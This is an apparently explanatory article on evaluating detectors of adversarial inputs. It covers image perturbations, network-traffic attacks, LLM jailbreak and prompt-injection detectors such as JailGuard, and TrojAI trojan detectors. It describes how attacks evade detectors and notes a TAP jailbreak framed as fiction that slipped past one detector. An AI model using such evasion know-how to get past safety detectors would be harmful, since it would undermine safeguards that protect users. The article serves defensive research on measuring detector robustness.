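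Random splits can hide this problem too. According to research summarised in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), they raise the area under the curve by several percentage points compared with tests that leave out a whole dataset, and many of the features that detectors rely on are shortcuts specific to one dataset. JailGuard's 70% split was random. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a stricter setup, tuning on three datasets and testing on other sources. One of its tests mixes new injections with harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, so a detector can't succeed just by spotting those words.

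### What is different about prompts

An attacker can rewrite a prompt completely, and researchers have no agreed limit on how much it may change, so there is no natural worst-case detection rate like the one for images with a cap on pixel changes. It can even be unclear whether a prompt is an attack. For example, JailGuard missed a TAP prompt that asked how a character in a story might carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The model answered it as an ordinary question.

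People also write many of the attacks. A designer can generate more adversarial images by running PGD on another thousand photographs, but can't use an algorithm to produce the jailbreaks that people will invent next year. *PromptShield* (2025) includes injections that real attackers have used, so its test is more realistic, but it still covers only past attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) criticises classifiers that alter prompts because they need labelled jailbreaks for training and don't account for how jailbreaks change over time.

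Finally, each variant requires another run of the language model, a drawback that *SALLIE* (2026) also notes for JailGuard and similar defences. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking one prompt with eight variants costs about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. Testing one combination on their 10,000 text prompts therefore takes 80,000 queries and costs about $100. A designer could store the responses and reuse them to compare many combinations, but would need new queries for every added transformation, attack or model.

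## How can a defender choose a combination with less risk of overfitting?

To avoid choosing a combination that scored well by luck or depends too much on the known attacks, a defender can hold back some images or attacks from the selection, change the selection rule, or rely less on known attacks. None of these remedies addresses both risks on its own.

### Three sets of images instead of two

The defender needs separate sets of images for setting the thresholds, choosing the combination and measuring how well the chosen combination works. Legitimate images are enough for setting the thresholds, but the other two steps also require adversarial images. The defender runs the final test once, on the chosen combination only. If a disappointing result leads the defender to go back and try other combinations, the test images have been used for selection, and testing the next choice requires new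 ones.

A defender should put each original photograph and all the adversarial examples made from it in the same set. Suppose the model easily mistakes one picture of a frog for a cat. If the CW2 version of that picture is used to choose the combination and the BIM version is in the final test, the test partly repeats the selection. Ben Hmida and Khan prevent this by assigning each input, together with all its adversarial examples, to training, validation or testing. For prompts, a defender would have to keep all the jailbreaks that share a template in the same set.

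Near-copies can also end up on both sides of a split. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested detectors that classify network traffic as benign or malicious. Each example is a flow, a summary of one exchange between two computers. About 18% of the 2.1 million flows were exact duplicates, which Zaro removed. Even then, a random split put flows from the same attack session on both sides. Zaro then trained on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested on the latest 30%. One detector caught 96.2% of known attacks, down from 99.9% with the random split, and its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%.

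The third set takes more computing time. On CIFAR-10, the eleven attack variants that Xu and colleagues used took about 21 minutes per photograph in total, so attacking 100 photographs took about a day and a half. Attacking another 100 for the final test would take just as long. Picking the best of many noisy scores would then not inflate the final result, although a test on 100 photographs is still imprecise.

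A US government programme called TrojAI measured both overfitting and a narrower kind of specialisation in a related field. It studied trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and a secret trigger sets off. A trojan detector examines a whole model instead of a single input, but its designers also tune it on known examples. In the programme's competition rounds, teams developed detectors on training models, then submitted them for testing on models the teams couldn't see. The organisers kept a third set, the holdout models, for testing the best submissions.

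*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after one round, the evaluators ran all the submissions on the training, test and holdout models. A detector that had memorised its training models should do much better on those than on the others. If a team had learned about the test models through repeated submissions, its detector should do much better on them than on the holdout models. The evaluators often saw a gap between the training models and the others, but not between the test and holdout models.

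One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it beat the round. The published examples cover only three teams, so they are limited evidence that reusing a test set does little harm.

To measure over-specialisation, the evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly elsewhere. One team's detectors from August 2020 worked a little on the December models and poorly on those from February 2021. Its February detectors did well on the August models too, which Reese and colleagues count as progress. But the team had already competed in the August round, so only tests on a later round's models show how a detector handles something new. Testing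 on holdout models from the same round couldn't have revealed these failures.

### Leaving out whole families of attacks

Leave-one-family-out selection tests the choice on attacks that had no influence on it:

1. Group the known attacks into families by how they work, and keep all variants and settings of an attack together.
2. Hide one family.
3. For each candidate combination, set the threshold on legitimate inputs and fit any learned parts on the remaining families.
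4. Pick the candidate that does best on the remaining families.
5. Measure that candidate's detection rate on the hidden family.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, hiding each family in turn.
7. Choose the final combination using all the families.

The results from step 5 estimate how well this way of choosing works on a new family. They don't directly measure the final combination, which may differ from the combinations tested. If the designer uses these results to choose between two selection rules, they become selection data too, and a fair test then needs another family.

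For a detector like feature squeezing, the procedure takes almost no extra work, because the designer can reuse the same scores and thresholds whichever family is hidden. Reusing them was enough to show that 1-bit rounding is weak against L0 attacks on MNIST. If the detector has learned parts, as AdvJudge does, the designer has to retrain it for each hidden family.

Hiding one variant of an attack rather than the whole family tests very little, because a detector trained on FGSM may also catch BIM and PGD, as in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*. Step 1 should therefore group BIM and PGD with FGSM. A family should also include each attack at several strengths, since a detector that catches a weak version may miss a strong one.

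Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and to hide whole attack families from training only as a check, but the substitute failed that check. The table compares the lowest detection rate under any of the main alterations with the average rate on six attack families, each hidden from training in turn. All thresholds were set to target a 1% false positive rate.

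| Detector | Altered known attacks | Hidden families |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (also uses decision trees) | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The random forest caught nearly twice as large a share of the hidden families as XGBoost did, but a designer who judged the two by altered attacks would have had no reason to prefer it.

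These results also depend heavily on how attacks are grouped into families. Every detector caught all the hidden DDoS attacks, which flood a target from many computers, probably because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service (DoS) attacks with similar traffic. But the two neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS flows when they had trained on DDoS but not DoS.

A single run can also be misleading. The random forest caught 81–85% of hidden port scans in two runs and 23–26% in the other three, though all five runs differed only in their random samples and starting points. XGBoost had a ROC-AUC of 0.949 on hidden port scans but caught only 10% of them at its threshold, so steps 4 and 5 should compare detection rates at a fixed false positive rate rather than ROC-AUC.

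When the inputs are prompts, a designer may need to hold out whole datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. The ROC-AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time. For three other language models, the gap between the two results was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

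Another classifier identified which collection a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. A detector can therefore learn the style of a collection instead of the traits of an attack, especially when a collection contains only attacks or only harmless prompts. Fomin warns that holding out one collection understates the problem if the others were made with similar methods.

Hiding each collection in turn requires one training run per collection, which took minutes with Fomin's simple classifiers but could be impractical with larger ones. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses a single training run, with four sources of jailbreaks for training and five others for testing. The result then depends more on which sources are used for training and which for testing.

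Performance doesn't always drop on a hidden attack family. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, the detector caught nearly every hidden attack and raised no false alarms. The harmless prompts for training, validation and testing were also separate, so reused prompts don't explain the lack of false alarms.

Even after holding out one family of attacks, a designer can overfit by choosing a setting based on results for that family. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tunes a prompt detector's threshold on all but one family of attacks and tests it on the remaining one. At the standard setting, the detector's average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, about 0.01 to 0.02 below another method's. But the other method's score used whichever of five window sizes did best on the held-out family, which a defender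 couldn't know in advance. That choice may account for the other method's entire lead.

### Judging by the worst attack

An average over all examples gives the most weight to the attacks with the most examples. XGBoost's 40.2% in Zaro's test is an average that weights the six hidden families equally. Weighting them by their number of test flows raises it to 70.0%, because the DoS and DDoS flows were both numerous and easy to detect.

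A defender can reduce the risk of overfitting by ranking combinations by their detection rate on the attack each one detects least often. The numbers in this invented example are detection rates in percent.

| Combination | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average of 1–3 | Worst of 1–3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 96 | 40 | 78 | 40 | 5 |
| B | 75 | 74 | 70 | 73 | 70 | 10 |
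| C | 45 | 41 | 43 | 43 | 41 | 20 |

On the first three attacks, A has the best average but B has the best worst case. An attacker who can try all three would soon settle on attack 3, which gets past A 60% of the time and past B 30% of the time. B is therefore safer against that attacker.

Now suppose that the designer adds attack 4, which changes images so much that people would notice at once. The worst-case rates become 5%, 10% and 20%, so this one unrepresentative attack leads the designer to choose C, although C does far worse than B on every attack that a real attacker might use.

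Judging each transformation by the attack it detects least often could have led to a poor choice on CIFAR-10. Median smoothing with a 2×2 window does worst on FGSM, where it detects 9 of 48 examples. The best versions of non-local means also do worst on FGSM, where they detect 8. Median smoothing therefore wins by one example. If it had detected two fewer, non-local means would have won, even though it detects only about 55% of all the examples, compared with 83.6% for median smoothing.

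Worst-case selection therefore makes the choice depend less on the mix of attacks but more on chance. A detection rate near 19% on 48 independent examples has a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a rate of 83.6% on all 543. Larger samples of the hardest attacks would reduce this variation but would require more attack runs. The designer could also require a minimum detection rate for every attack family and, among the combinations that reach it, pick the one with the best average. The designer should fix that minimum and the list of attacks before seeing any results.

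### Choosing without attack examples

A combination chosen without using adversarial examples can't overfit to them. In *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019) propose choosing transformations that preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary images and complement one another, which they call strategic teaming. Speed could be another criterion, since they took 0.19 seconds to rotate an image but 59 seconds to apply non-local means.

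Their ImageNet combination consists of 3×3 median smoothing and rotations of 9° and 6° in opposite directions. They report an average defence success rate of 83.5% over ten attacks. This rate counts both attacks that the defence flags and attacks that it repairs by restoring the correct answer, so it isn't a detection rate. Repairs account for 72.7 percentage points and flagged attacks for only 10.8.

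The 83.5% also conflicts with other figures in the paper. It is the average of eight printed values, one of which appears to be the accuracy on ordinary images. The separate results for all ten attacks average 82.8%, and the figure in the comparison with other defences is 79.7%.

Wei and colleagues also used the team purely as a detector. They either fixed the thresholds on the L1 distance in advance or set them using adversarial examples. The last row uses feature squeezing's best combination for ImageNet.

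| Transformations | Source of threshold | Threshold | Attacks flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 3×3, two rotations | Fixed in advance | 0.5 | 96.6% | 59% |
| Median 3×3, two rotations | Fixed in advance | 1.5 | 84.3% | 10% |
| Median 3×3, two rotations | Adversarial examples | 1.693 | 80.6% | 3.6% |
| 5-bit depth, median 2×2, non-local means | Adversarial examples | 1.254 | 79.5% | 5.5% |

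The first three rows mostly show the usual trade-off, since a lower threshold always flags at least as many attacks and ordinary images as a higher one. A designer who wants 3.6% false alarms can find the threshold from ordinary images alone, as Xu and colleagues did for their 5% target. The rows therefore don't show that setting a threshold requires adversarial examples.

Wei and colleagues' choice was probably not independent of the attacks. They tested twelve versions of the transformations on all ten attacks and published no rule for choosing their combination from the results. The combination includes 3×3 median smoothing, which on its own left the model with 61% accuracy on ordinary images, the second lowest of the twelve. A designer who looked only at ordinary images would have had little reason to include it.

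A defender can use ordinary images to rule out destructive transformations, but not to identify useful ones, because a transformation that did nothing would also leave those images undamaged. With one version of non-local means, accuracy was 70% on ordinary images, slightly above the 69.5% without any transformation, but only 5% on FGSM examples.

Diversity is harder to measure without attacks. Wei and colleagues measured it only for a second part of their defence, a team of other image classifiers that checks the model's answer. They used the kappa statistic, whose standard form for two classifiers is

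κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the share of images on which the two agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A low κ means that they often differ. A team of three with low κ averaged 94.9% success over the ten attacks, compared with 92.5% for a random team of three. But the low-κ team also replaced a weaker classifier with the strongest one available, so diversity may not explain the gain.

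Measuring how diverse transformations are on legitimate images could mislead a defender. Under feature squeezing's maximum rule, transformations that disturb different legitimate images raise the shared threshold. The defender wants transformations that disturb the same few legitimate images but catch different attacks, and needs attack examples to check the latter.

Avoiding attack examples can also discard useful information. Zaro trained two detectors on benign traffic alone, and at a 1% false positive rate they caught an average of 10.5% and 4.6% of the attacks. All four detectors trained on other attack families did better on the hidden ones. A sensible compromise is to use legitimate inputs to set thresholds and remove destructive candidates, then use known attacks to choose among the rest.

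### Attacking every candidate

A designer who expects informed attackers can attack each candidate combination with full knowledge of its transformations and threshold, then keep the one that detects these attacks best. This is the most direct way to avoid choosing a combination that works only against attackers who don't take it into account.

Adaptive testing is also slow. A designer can make static examples once and test every candidate on them, but must make new adaptive examples for each candidate. The adaptive attack that Xu and colleagues ran took about 20 seconds per digit image. At that speed, attacking 100 images for each of 78 combinations would take about 43 hours, and colour photographs would probably take longer.

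Attacking only the combinations with the best static rates would save time but could discard good candidates, such as 3-bit rounding on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues needed much larger changes to defeat it than to defeat median smoothing.

The choice can also overfit to the attack used to compare candidates. If that attack works poorly against some candidates, they will look robust and the designer will tend to pick them. In Zaro's tests with the largest permitted changes, the convolutional network caught 75.8% of malicious flows when the attacks were computed on a different model. It caught 22.0% when the attacks used its own gradients, and 18.7% when a search repeatedly queried its score. A designer who tested only with the first kind of attack would have greatly overrated this detector.

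Decision trees have no gradients, so Zaro attacked them with searches that query the detector's score and target the points where the trees split the data. Zaro also used an exact solver to prove that, with moderate changes, at least 99.8% of the tested attacks couldn't evade either tree-based detector within the permitted limits. Designers of image detectors rarely have such a proof, but they can attack the chosen combination with a stronger method that wasn't used to choose it. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked their tuned random transformations this way, and accuracy on Imagenette fell to 6.3%.

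Even a combination that withstands this final attack may miss attacks from a different family. Fomin likewise treats tests on hidden datasets and tests against adaptive attackers as complementary.

### What to report

Readers can judge how far to trust a chosen combination if its designers report:

- The number of combinations they tried, including any they dropped early, and whether earlier results influenced which ones they tried next.
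- The attacks, settings and legitimate inputs they used for the choice, how many separate photographs or prompts these came from, and the rule that picked the winner.
- The false positive rate on fresh legitimate inputs, with the number of inputs. On only 100 images, a true rate of 5% could plausibly appear as anything from 1% to 9%.
- The detection rate for each attack, with the number of successful examples and the spread between repeated runs.
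- The results on hidden families, separately from those on known attacks, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far give them.
- The results of an adaptive attack on the final combination, with the permitted changes, the attack's computing budget and whether the same attack helped to choose the winner. If the designers ran no such attack, they should say so, as Ben Hmida and Khan do.
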